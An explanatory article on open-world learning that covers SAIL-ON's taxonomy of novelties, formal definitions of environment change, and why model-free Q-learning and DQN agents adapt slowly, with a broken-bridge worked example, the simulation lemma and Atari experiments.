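# Open-World Learning: How Agents Cope with Changed Environments After Deployment, and Why Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Fails

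## The assumption of a fixed world, and what counts as a novelty

Open-world learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies agents whose environments change after deployment. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, and its environment is whatever it acts on, including other agents. Designers of game-playing programs and robot controllers usually assume that the objects, physics and goal will be the same in use as in training. Researchers in open-world learning drop this assumption. Their agent has to notice that something has changed, work out what, and recover within a few attempts, without a new round of training.

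The field took its present shape in 2019, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme named SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). DARPA's announcement (2019) acknowledged that AI systems beat the best human players at chess and Go, which have rigid rules, but said they adapt badly to the conditions troops meet, such as weather, unfamiliar terrain and an adversary's surprises. Much of the later work compares two families of agent. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent trained by trial and error needs a great many interactions to adapt to a changed environment, whereas an agent with an explicit model can find and replace only the part of the model that is wrong. Their own agent, HYDRA, belongs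 to the second family, so they are not neutral. Testing their claim requires specifying what sort of change is at issue, and theorists agree about that less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Where an agent keeps the assumption

In the CartPole simulation, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second to keep the pole from falling. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual settings: gravity of 9.8, a cart of mass 1.0, and a push of force 10. An attempt, or episode, fails once the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle changes, but not gravity.

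Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the cart, the laws of mechanics determine the transition function, and the reward is the time the pole stays up. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, such as "push right when the pole leans right."

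P does not depend on time, so the same push in the same state has the same odds of each outcome today and next month. This is the fixed-world assumption in mathematical form. A well-known extension, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), covers agents that cannot see the whole state. It adds an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Mohan and colleagues point out that this function is also fixed.

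Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error, and model-free reinforcement learning does this without an explicit model of how the environment works. A standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes in the four numbers and estimates the long-run reward for each of the two pushes. The agent takes the push with the higher estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights until the estimates fit the rewards received. Because gravity was 9.8 in every training episode, that assumption is spread across all the weights rather than stored in any one of them. The training procedure can entrench it further. Mohan and colleagues note that standard algorithms often make smaller updates as experience accumulates, which suits a fixed world better than a changing one.

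A model-based agent chooses its actions by predicting their results. The agent that Boult and colleagues built for their demonstration simulates each of the two pushes one step ahead and chooses the one whose predicted result is closer to an upright, motionless pole. Its model stores gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the force of the push as numbers that a person can read and change, so the fixed-world assumption is written explicitly in the model.

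If gravity doubled, both agents would be wrong, but only the second has a specific place where the error could be corrected. Not all model-based agents have this advantage, because some learn their model as a neural network, which puts the assumption back in the weights. Mohan and colleagues base their argument on two narrower properties of their models. The models are explicit, and they are compositional, meaning that a separate element describes each aspect of the environment, such as the flight of a ball or its bounce.

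An agent can also be wrong about its world without performing worse. Boult and colleagues fixed their cart agent's internal numbers at the old values and tested it in altered worlds. To their surprise, it balanced the pole just as well when gravity or the length of the pole had changed. Its performance fell only at the physical limits, for example when the push was too weak to counter gravity at all. A steady horizontal force on the cart did reduce performance, and stronger forces reduced it more. The sideways force changes which push is right, whereas gravity presumably mostly changes how fast the pole falls, not which way to push. An experimenter who varied only gravity could therefore mistake a rigid agent for an adaptive one.

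### Two closed worlds, and the limits on retraining

Agent designers often use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that the world is fixed, meaning that its objects, rules and goals stay as they were at design or training time. The term can be confusing because it already had a different meaning in logic, where it is the rule that whatever is not known to be true counts as false. For example, if a timetable lists no train at three in the morning, then under this rule there is none. Databases and many planning programs use this rule, which assumes that a list of facts is complete at one moment.

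An agent can drop either assumption and keep the other. A POMDP agent assigns probabilities to many facts it can't observe, but takes its transition function as given. A planner may treat every unlisted fact as false and still revise its action rules after a plan fails. HYDRA comes close to the second case. Its models are written in PDDL+, a formal planning language that combines discrete actions and events with continuous processes such as motion under gravity. A PDDL+ model must explicitly state all its components and variables.

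In agent design, a closed world also allows some novelty. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues write in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* that a closed-world agent may meet new instances of things it knows, and may even cope with examples from outside the range of its training. Its designers assume that no conceptual change relevant to the task will occur. The paper's example of such a change is a self-driving car that finds the bridge closed and would have to discover that car ferries exist.

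An agent can still learn under the condition "without retraining". *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) excludes agents that have the time and experience to train again from scratch or to adapt over the long term. It also excludes updates by developers, as when a maker of automated cars collects data from its fleet, retrains, and ships a new version. The agent may do anything it can by itself, during operation and on little experience, including revising a model, switching strategies, exploring, or adjusting network weights. A DQN that keeps learning after the change is therefore allowed, and if it has trouble, the cause will be the number of episodes it needs.

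No one has fixed how many episodes are too many for an agent to take to adapt. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, requires only that the agent revise its expertise faster than the environment changes, and calls the millions of runs typical of reinforcement learning impractical for physical settings without a simulator. Between these limits, what counts as fast depends on the setting. Recovering after some hundreds of episodes is quick in a video game but too slow to be useful underwater. The condition does not limit training before deployment, so a designer may train an agent on any amount of data from the original environment and may deliberately vary that environment.

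### A formal definition

Mohan and colleagues describe an environment as a tuple of six parts, E = (S, A, H, F, G, O). The symbols have the following meanings, illustrated with the cart.

- S is the set of states the environment can be in: every combination of cart position, pole angle and so on, whether or not the agent can observe it.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent: push left, push right.
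- H is the set of happenings, the changes that occur without the agent. Gravity pulls on the pole whatever the agent does. In a harder version of the task spheres fly through the space around the cart.
- F is the transition function. It takes a state together with an action or a happening and returns the next state, F: S × (A ∪ H) → S.
- G, a subset of S, contains the goal states, here those in which the pole has stayed up for the required number of steps. For a reinforcement learning agent a reward function can take its place.
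- O is the observation function, which determines what the agent perceives of a given state.

A novelty is a function ν that modifies one or more of the six parts of E and returns a new environment, written ν(E) → E′. A sideways force on the cart alters F. A third available push alters A, a broken angle sensor alters O, and an order to keep the cart near the left edge alters G. One change often alters several parts.

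The same notation defines the agent's three tasks. A model-based agent carries an internal model D that approximates the environment, D ≈ E. After the novelty, D no longer fits the environment E′. Detection is recognising that the environment is now E′. Characterisation is working out the difference between E and E′ in terms of the elements of D. Accommodation is changing D into a D′ that fits E′. A DQN has no such model, so it cannot characterise a novelty in this sense, and the task cannot be used to compare model-based and model-free agents. Detection and accommodation can still be compared through behaviour, by checking whether the agent signalled a change and whether its performance recovered.

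In Mohan and colleagues' experiments, a trial consists of N episodes. After the first k episodes, the experimenters introduce one novelty, which persists for the remaining N − k. The agent is not told when the change happens or what it is. The restriction to a single novelty borrows from fault diagnosis, where two simultaneous failures are far rarer than one if components fail independently. The analogy is reasonable for machines but weaker for agents that move about. Langley's leading example is an underwater vehicle, built for coastal water, that enters a new region and meets poor visibility, distorted sonar, strong currents and kelp that fouls its propellers. These changes are not independent, because they all result from the same move.

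Noise and partial observability are both part of E, though to the agent they can resemble novelty. If the force of each push varies a little at random, that variation is part of the transition function, and a good model includes it. If the range of the variation permanently doubles, F has changed, and Mohan and colleagues count this as a novelty. Partial observability is similar. The cart agent cannot observe gravity either before or after the change, but it faces a novelty if the function O changes because a sensor fails or becomes noisier.

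A single odd observation could come from a changed world or an unlucky episode, and an agent has to gather several before it can tell which. A low confidence score is not an adequate substitute. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning and the Unknown* that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into known classes, may misclassify an input of an unknown kind with full confidence.

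Gradual drift is harder to separate from novelty. Holder and colleagues and Langley both speak of sudden changes, and Langley adds that the new conditions must be fairly stable, or there would be nothing lasting to learn. But ν(E) → E′ does not require the change to be sudden, so a thousand tiny novelties in a row could represent the gradual wear of the bearings. Mohan and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe their problem as a special case of model maintenance, an older problem in which the model must be updated as the world drifts. Their version has one drift instead of many. The distinction depends on how fast the world changes, because the methods of this field are not needed if ordinary continued learning can keep up.

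How long a change lasts also affects whether it counts as a novelty. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a drone over the Amazon rainforest: a spider's web tangles a rotor, a large bird attacks from above, fog comes down, and humidity occasionally shorts the camera controller. Some of these problems last, and others are over in a minute. The drone cannot tell from the first bird attack whether it was an isolated accident or whether the region is full of such birds, which would be a change in H.

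### New to whom?

The function ν describes a change in the environment without referring to any agent, but Mohan and colleagues define novelty from the agent's perspective, as a shift that the agent's model does not contain and its training did not include. Goel and colleagues similarly define a novelty as an aspect of the environment that an agent cannot derive from what it knows, so a mass spectrometer is a novelty to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it. They then sort novelties by their effect on one agent's task, which means the same object can fall into different categories for different agents. Prohibitive novelties prevent the agent from finding a working plan unless it accounts for them. Obstructive ones make a particular skill fail, which matters only if the plan uses that skill. Beneficial ones allow a shorter plan, and nuisances neither help nor harm, though they may add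 some effort.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of time or observer. They object to defining it relative to an agent because, if novelty depended on an agent's history, two agents would face the same novelty only if their histories were identical, and a fair comparison would be impossible.

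Both sides are partly right, and distinguishing a transformation from a novelty eases the dispute. The change from E to E′ is a transformation, and an experimenter can apply the same one to every agent under test. Whether it is a novelty for a given agent depends on what that agent saw beforehand. Suppose one cart agent trained only at gravity 9.8, and another trained on values from 5 to 20. A shift to 15 is the same transformation for both but a novelty only for the first. If the second agent then balances the pole without trouble, its success shows that its training was broad, not that it adapted. Reports that omit what each agent saw before the test cannot support a conclusion about adaptation, however carefully the experimenters matched the changes.

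### The eight types

The SAIL-ON teams sorted possible novelties into a list that they revised several times. The final version, which Holder and colleagues present with examples from chess, has eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | Other entities that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
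| | Actions | Behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements independent of any particular entity | Every three turns all pieces move forward one square |
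| | Goals | Objectives of other agents | A win requires capturing one piece of each type |
| | Events | Changes of state that no agent directly wills | Captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay |

The programme called this a hierarchy. Molineaux and colleagues keep the word only for historical reasons and say that nobody should expect the types to form one. The boundaries between types are also unclear. For example, pieces that move forward every third turn and pieces that return after capture could plausibly swap places in the table. Molineaux and colleagues report that the verbal definitions were loose enough that the groups generating novelties applied different standards.

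HYDRA's designers use a slightly different list of eight types: attribute, class, action, interaction, activity, constraints, goals and processes. They separate a change to a known object, such as a heavier cart, from a new kind of object, and they have no separate types for agents or relations. They put a global change of gravity under "constraints", while the SAIL-ON list puts it under "environment". Both lists include "goals", but the term refers to the objectives of other agents in the SAIL-ON list and to a change in the agent's own purpose in HYDRA's. The three test environments HYDRA's designers used contain no examples of action or goals novelties, so their tests cover at most six of the eight types.

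### What a theory of novelty must contain

Those who called for a theory of novelty wanted more than a list of types, but they differed on what the theory should do. Ted Senator, the DARPA manager who set up SAIL-ON, presented the programme to prospective bidders in March 2019 with nine varieties of novelty, which Langley's paper lists as object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. The written call that followed, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. It acknowledges that the first hierarchy might have too many levels, too few, or levels in the wrong order. The eventual goal is a theory that describes novelty qualitatively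 and also makes predictions, using quantitative measures that correspond to the difficulty a novelty imposes on AI systems.

Langley says a theory of novelty first needs a description of environments, which he builds from four parts: a setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints on what can occur. The theory is then a set of transformations on these parts, and a full one would include a formal language for stating them. He wants the theory to yield falsifiable hypotheses and offers two. The first is that agents should recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. The second is that global changes should disrupt agents more than local ones, but agents should recover from them sooner because a change that appears everywhere provides more evidence of what changed.

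Boult and colleagues argue that a theory built on a catalogue of transformations must be incomplete, because if one can generate the possible worlds and the steps between them, those worlds form a closed world by definition. Their framework instead provides a test for novelty. For a given task, one specifies a function d that measures how dissimilar two states of the world are, and a threshold δ. A state w′ is a world novelty if d(w, w′) > δ for every state w that the agent has met so far. A second function, applied to what reaches the agent's sensors, defines observation novelty in the same way. A third kind, agent novelty, occurs when the agent cannot match an input to any of its internal states, or matches it to one reserved for unfamiliar inputs.

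One kind of novelty can occur without the others. The world may change without affecting the observations, or a transmission glitch may produce strange observations when the world has not changed. To determine whether a novelty matters, the framework measures regret separately from dissimilarity. Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action available. The cart simulations show why both measurements are needed. Changing the force of the push made the old model's predictions wrong, which produced dissimilarity, but the unadapted agent's regret stayed at zero over a wide range of forces.

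Every choice of functions and thresholds gives a different theory, and they say there are infinitely many for any task. This makes the framework general but hard to apply, because only an oracle with access to the true state of the world can run the test for world novelty, and someone must first decide which dissimilarities count. Their charge of incompleteness also applies, in a weaker form, to their own framework, which begins by choosing a space of world states with a fixed number of dimensions. They do allow that the real world may change in ways outside anyone's assumptions, including the oracle's.

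Molineaux and colleagues follow the constructive approach that Langley sketched. They define T-SAL, a language close to PDDL+ that can describe an environment and any sequence of edits to it. R-transformations edit the dynamics, for instance by adding an action that passes a cart's velocity on to a block. T-transformations edit the process that generates starting conditions, for instance by doubling the blocks' initial speeds. For each of the eight SAIL-ON types, they then write a formal test for whether a given sequence of edits belongs to it. Object novelty, for example, requires a new type of object, a new property of objects, or a new starting distribution for such a property. The property must also affect the dynamics or how performance is scored, so repainting the blocks would not qualify.

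The last of the four approaches is the most useful for comparing how well agents adapt, because it lets two laboratories apply the same change to two agents. It doesn't show whether the change mattered, but Boult and colleagues provide a way to determine that. None of this provides the measure of difficulty that DARPA asked for. Six years after the call, Holder and colleagues, including Langley and Senator, wrote that there is no clear way to measure in advance how hard a task will be, because difficulty depends too heavily on the agent.

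### Is every novelty only a hidden variable?

One could object that novelty needs no separate theory because every novelty is a case of partial observability. Let E be the cart's world with gravity at 9.8, and let E′ be the same world with gravity at 15. Both fit inside a larger environment in which gravity is a variable that the agent can't observe and that happens to jump from 9.8 to 15. The rules of the larger environment never change. More generally, let θ stand for everything that differs between the small environments, and let Θ be the set of values it can take. A state of the larger environment is a pair (s, θ), and its transition function updates s according to the rules that θ selects and occasionally changes θ. This is an ordinary POMDP, so by this argument an agent that handles hidden variables well can also handle novelty.

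The objection is mathematically sound, because anyone who can write down both E and E′ can write down a process that contains both. Boult and colleagues set up the cart problem this way. Their world state includes gravity, the masses and the force of the push as well as the position of the cart, and the agent observes only four components. The distinction between novelty and partial observability therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of E. The construction also has practical uses. For example, an agent that represents a range of possible values for gravity can estimate the right one from a few falls of the pole.

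For an agent to use the larger process, however, its designer has to supply the set Θ before deployment, along with the dynamics for each θ and some idea of how likely each is. A designer could easily list gravity, but would be unlikely to list one of the changes that experimenters made to HYDRA's cart environment, in which nearby blocks attract the pole. Goel and colleagues give designers' inability to foresee every possible state as the central motive for work on novelty, and Mohan and colleagues call the space of possible shifts infinite.

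Dietterich (2024), in a talk on AI in open worlds, drew three nested regions, with the universe that a system models inside the known universe, and the known universe inside the possible one. Conventional safety engineering lists the known hazards, puts a margin around each and designs a controller that respects the margins. It doesn't cover hazards outside the known universe, such as the first OneWheel (a one-wheeled electric board) that an automated car encounters. Even the known universe can be too large to consider in full. Ten hidden variables with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and an agent could not weigh them all in the time it takes a pole to fall.

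The reply works by specifying whose larger process is meant. A change is a novelty for an agent when the corresponding θ lies outside the set that its designer gave it or that its training covered. This is equivalent to the agent-relative definition.

The reply also applies, though, to an agent that repairs its own model, since that agent can search only the models it can reach through edits its designer made possible. Goel and colleagues note in a footnote that an agent's stock of representations is a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. HYDRA's designers similarly recommend modelling as many relevant aspects of the environment as is feasible, so that later repairs have something to act on. Both kinds of agent therefore have a Θ. The repairing agent's may be much larger, since a handful of elements and edits combine into very many models, and the agent need not weigh the alternatives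 until something has gone wrong. These advantages are real, but they are differences of degree. If no available edit can express a change, the agent can notice that its predictions fail but cannot identify why.

The organisers of SAIL-ON tried to control how far designers could foresee a change by keeping the specific test novelties secret from them. The designers still knew the eight types of novelty and knew that their agents would face every type.

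## Theory: why a learned policy fails when the environment changes

The claim that trial-and-error learners adapt slowly is based on what they store. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that model-free methods often need less memory than model-based ones because they do not store a model of the environment. This becomes a disadvantage when the environment changes, because the agent has no model to correct.

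### The equation behind the stored values

The argument is easiest to follow for Q-learning, the method on which the DQN builds. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. After enough training, these numbers solve the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Q\*(s, a) is the long-run reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. P is the transition function, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a, and the sum averages over the possible next states. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward's value for each step the agent has to wait for it. The maximum is the value of the best action a′ in the next state.

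The equation depends on the transitions P, so changing them generally changes the values. After such a change, the table still holds the values for the old P.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the rule by which the agent fills in the table. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it sets

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where the learning rate α determines how much the latest experience counts. P does not appear. The observed next state takes its place, adjusts one entry and plays no further part. Watkins and Dayan present it as a merit that the agent need not build maps of its world. But an entry of 0.9 could mean a certain reward of 1 one step later (with γ at 0.9), or a 90 per cent chance of a reward of 1 straight away, and nothing in the table tells the two apart. An agent that finds the entry to be wrong therefore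 can't tell which fact about the world is out of date.

Their proof that the table converges to Q\* covers a single, unchanging process. It requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The rates must therefore shrink towards zero, so a constant rate, such as the 0.1 in the example below, does not meet the requirements.

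### A broken bridge

Suppose an agent starts at S and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal across a river. One action takes it to B, the square at the near end of a bridge, and a second takes it across to the goal. A detour from S reaches the goal in four actions. No other step earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. After the agent has thoroughly learned both routes, the bridge breaks, and going forward from B now leaves it at B.

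| State and action | Stored value, bridge intact | Correct value, bridge broken |
|---|---|---|
| S, go to the bridge | 0.9 | 0.590 |
| S, take the detour | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| B, go forward | 1 | 0.590 |
| B, go back to S | 0.81 | 0.656 |

A single transition has changed, and three of the four values are now wrong.

Suppose the Q-learning agent has a learning rate of 0.1 and always takes the action with the highest stored value. At B it tries to go forward, receives nothing and stays at B, where going forward still has the highest stored value. The update lowers that value from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.99, and each further failure multiplies it by 0.99. The value falls this slowly because the update's target includes the same wrong estimate. After 20 failures the value is 0.818, still above the 0.81 for going back. After 21 it is 0.8097, so the agent turns back.

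At S, the stored values are still 0.9 for the bridge and 0.729 for the detour, so the agent walks straight back to the bridge. Each trip lowers the bridge's value at S a little, and each stay at B may include another failed crossing. The full calculation gives 32 failed crossings and 17 walks back to S before the agent first takes the detour. It reaches the goal on its 70th action. Random exploration might send the agent down the detour once by luck, but it would not speed up the correction much, because the detour's value was already correct and the bridge's values have to fall.

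A planner stores the transition itself, in this case that moving forward from B leads to the goal. After one failure, it changes that entry to "forward from B leads to B" and solves the Bellman equation again, which gives the last column of the table. It then goes back, takes the detour and reaches the goal on its seventh action.

### How much of the gap is due to the model

The comparison favors the planner, which gave one failure full weight, while the learner gave it a weight of one tenth. With a learning rate of 1, the value of going forward drops to 0.9 and then to 0.81, so the learner turns back after two or three failures, depending on how it breaks the tie. Most of those 21 failures thus come from the low learning rate, but a higher rate would make the learner's estimates change too much after each result wherever outcomes vary by chance.

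The remaining difference is which values each agent can update after one observation. The learner changes one entry per step, so it has to revisit S to learn that the bridge now has a lower value from there. The planner can recompute the values at S while it is still at B. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) identifies model-based behaviour by this ability to use new information to update states the agent has not recently visited. Neuroscience experiments on rodents and people inspired its test for this ability.

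Suppose the planner is also cautious and estimates the chance of a successful crossing as the share of past attempts that succeeded, and that it has already crossed 100 times. If the chance is p and the agent keeps trying, going forward is worth p / (0.1 + 0.9p), which is less than the 0.656 for going back only when p is below about 16 per cent. The planner needs 525 failures before its estimate falls that low. A Q-learning agent whose learning rate shrinks as one over the number of attempts, which satisfies Watkins and Dayan's conditions, needs more than 700 before it first turns back. An explicit model therefore does not guarantee fast recovery. The planner recovers quickly only if it treats the failure as a sign that the world has changed and stops averaging it with the old crossings, so the argument depends on detecting the change as much as on having a model.

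Model-free agents can also keep a record of past transitions. A DQN normally stores them in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Watkins and Dayan recognized that replay blurs the distinction between model-free and model-based learning, because an agent that replays its stored experience without limit learns the best actions for the sample it has observed, as would a planner using a model estimated from that sample. After the bridge breaks, though, the buffer is full of successful crossings. An agent that replayed all of them would be in the same position as the planner that needs 525 failures, and deleting the whole buffer would also erase what the agent has recorded about the detour.

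Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, ran an experiment close to the bridge example. His Dyna agents learned a 6-by-9 maze by trial and error and built a model of it as they went, practising ten imagined steps in the model for every real one. After 1,000 steps, Sutton blocked the short path to the goal and opened a longer one. In averages over 50 runs, the two agents based on Q-learning reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. A third agent, Dyna-AHC, which stored its policy separately from its estimates of how good each state was, earned almost nothing for the remaining 2,000 steps, even though it also kept updating its model. Sutton concluded only that the Q-learning version seemed easier to adapt. The result shows that a correct model doesn't help if the agent is slow to turn it into a new policy. Even the Q-learning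 agents took far longer to adapt than the ideal planner, which needs only a single failure, partly because they first had to discover the longer path.

General results on data efficiency favour model-based methods, but they apply to agents that learn one fixed environment from scratch, with states and actions few enough to list in a table. Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms can learn from the smallest possible number of samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, in each of the three standard ways of collecting data. Many classical model-free methods, including standard versions of Q-learning, need more samples in some regimes, and nobody knows whether a model-free method could match the model-based ones while still using less memory. More relevant to novelty, Chen and colleagues also note that an agent can often reuse a learned model for a new task without further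 interaction. If the goal moves but the transitions stay the same, a planner that knows the new goal has nothing to relearn, whereas a table of action values was computed for the old goal.

### The simulation lemma

The bridge is only one example, but a result called the simulation lemma limits how much the value of any policy can change when the transitions change. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to a 2002 paper on exploration by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, though Watkins and Dayan had already used a similar fact in their proof.

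Take two environments with the same states and actions, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference between their expected rewards. Let ε_T be the largest difference between their transitions, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all next states. Moving one per cent of the probability from one next state to another gives an ε_T of 0.02. Then for every policy π and every state s,

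|V^π(s) − V′^π(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V^π(s) and V′^π(s) are the discounted rewards that the policy can expect from s in the two environments. Researchers usually take one environment to be the real world and the other to be an agent's imperfect model of it. The inequality works equally well with the world before a change and the world after it.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead over which reward still counts. The reward term grows in proportion to the horizon. The transition term grows with the square of the horizon, because the agent can meet a wrong transition over about one horizon of steps, and each one can remove up to about one horizon's worth of later reward.

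Lobel and Parr show that this bound is far too pessimistic for long horizons. The usual proof adds a new error at every step, even for courses of events that have already diverged, and so it soon counts more than the whole of the probability. They instead follow the part that the two worlds still share. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t is left after t steps, and a change in transitions can cost reward only on the rest. Summing over all steps gives

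|V^π(s) − V′^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

Lobel and Parr use an example to prove that no smaller bound is possible. In the original world, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the changed world, at each step it has probability ε_T/2 of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it cannot leave. The table gives both bounds for an ε_T of 0.02 and unchanged rewards.

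| Discount γ | Effective horizon, also the highest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

If the transitions change by one per cent, a policy can lose at most a twelfth of the highest possible value over a horizon of ten steps, but up to nine tenths over a thousand steps. The original bound on the last line is useless because no policy can lose more than 1,000. The same pattern holds for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, where the original transition term is ε_T H(H − 1)/4 for H steps. By Lobel and Parr's calculation, a policy could lose up to 113 of the 200 points in a 200-step balancing task with a reward of 1 per step if the transitions change by one per cent.

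This explains how a small change can ruin a long task, but it doesn't show that either family of agent copes better. The lemma applies to any fixed policy, whether it came from a table of values or from a planner with an outdated model. Lobel and Parr add that the best policy for one environment, when used in the other, falls short of the best policy there by at most twice the bound. This also holds for both families. The lemma doesn't cover how quickly an agent recovers.

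The bound is also a worst-case limit, and most changes do less damage. In the bridge example, all the probability at B moves, so ε_T takes its maximum of 2 and the bound allows a loss of almost everything. A policy that always took the detour would lose nothing but have the same bound, because ε_T measures the largest change anywhere, including places the policy never goes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the bound that partly addresses this. It measures the model's error on data collected by an earlier policy and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from that one. The added term matters when a planner has just changed its route. If the flood that broke the bridge also washed out the detour, the planner's corrected model would be right about the bridge but wrong about the detour it takes next.

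### Where the argument does not hold

An agent chooses by comparing values, so its old policy stays the best one if a change makes every value wrong but leaves their order the same. Suppose the bridge is slippery instead of broken, so that each attempt to cross succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent at B. The bridge remains the better route from S as long as p is above about 0.3, so the old policy would still be best even if a crossing that used to be certain failed two times out of three. A planner that diagnosed the slippery bridge perfectly would choose the same route and do no better. Boult and colleagues' cart agent, which balanced the pole equally well after gravity changed, is another example.

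A change can also make a better action available while the old ones work as well as before. In a second experiment, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps without closing the longer path. Only one of his three agents found it, although all three had models. That agent received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time, proportional to the square root of the time elapsed. The bonus slightly lowered its rate of reward while the maze stayed the same. The other two agents' predictions did not fail, so they had nothing to correct. An explicit model helps most when the change breaks something the agent uses.

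The argument also assumes a policy that maps the present state to an action. If the policy has memory, its action can also depend on what has happened so far, so the agent can take different actions from the same square B. Suppose an agent with memory trains on many rivers, some with broken bridges. If fewer than about 46 per cent of the bridges are broken, the best policy it can learn is to try the bridge first, then go back and take the detour if the attempt fails. On a broken bridge this agent reaches the goal on its seventh action, exactly as the planner does, without changing any of its weights. It may have learned this by model-free reinforcement learning. Because its training included broken bridges, the break is not a novelty for this agent. The Bellman argument applies to policies trained on one environment, and experiments are needed to show how far memory helps with changes that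 the training did not include.

A planner also needs computation to find its new policy. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied how much computation an agent needs to update its values after the smallest possible change, in which one action in one state becomes more likely to lead to one next state and less likely to lead to another. In the worst case, the time per change is nearly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps, even if the agent only needs a rough value for its starting state. The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logical problems are. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting the computation may be better than updating. Adding a new action to a state takes much less computation, and the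 amount depends on the number of steps and the accuracy required. A planner may therefore need very little experience but a great deal of computation. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that planning in PDDL+ is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can solve every such problem. In a small world like the bridge, however, the computation is trivial.

Unlike the table in the bridge example, a model learned as a neural network has no separate entry to correct. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that two well-known agents with such models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly to local changes. Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to learn after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity, which the table does not have.

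Even a planner with an explicit model is limited by what that model can express. Suppose the planner can adjust only the size of the reward at the goal. No adjustment will make its model predict that the agent stays at B, and lowering the reward reduces the value of both routes by the same factor, so the planner keeps trying the bridge forever. The Q-learning agent gives up after 32 failures because its values fall whatever the cause. If the planner can instead adjust the number of actions a crossing takes, it will raise that number after each failure, then go back and take the detour once its estimate for crossing from B exceeds five. It then behaves correctly, but its model contains a readable, false estimate of how long the bridge takes to cross.

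## Experiments that change the environment of trained model-free agents

The Bellman argument concerns a table in which every state has its own entries. A deep network computes its values from features that many states share, so what it learned in one version of a game might carry over to another. Only experiments can show how often that happens. In some, researchers freeze a trained agent's weights and test it in an altered environment, which measures how robust the old policy is. In others, they continue training after the change to see whether the agent recovers. Only continued training tests adaptation directly, but most of the best-known failures come from frozen agents.

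### Frozen agents in altered games

Many Atari 2600 games have several modes, which Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used as a ready-made set of small environment changes in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then ran the frozen agents for 100 episodes in each of nine altered modes. To find out what score was achievable in each altered mode, they also trained new agents in it from scratch for 50 million frames. The table gives some of their averages over five runs.

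| Game and change | Score in the default mode | Frozen agent after the change | New agent trained on the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
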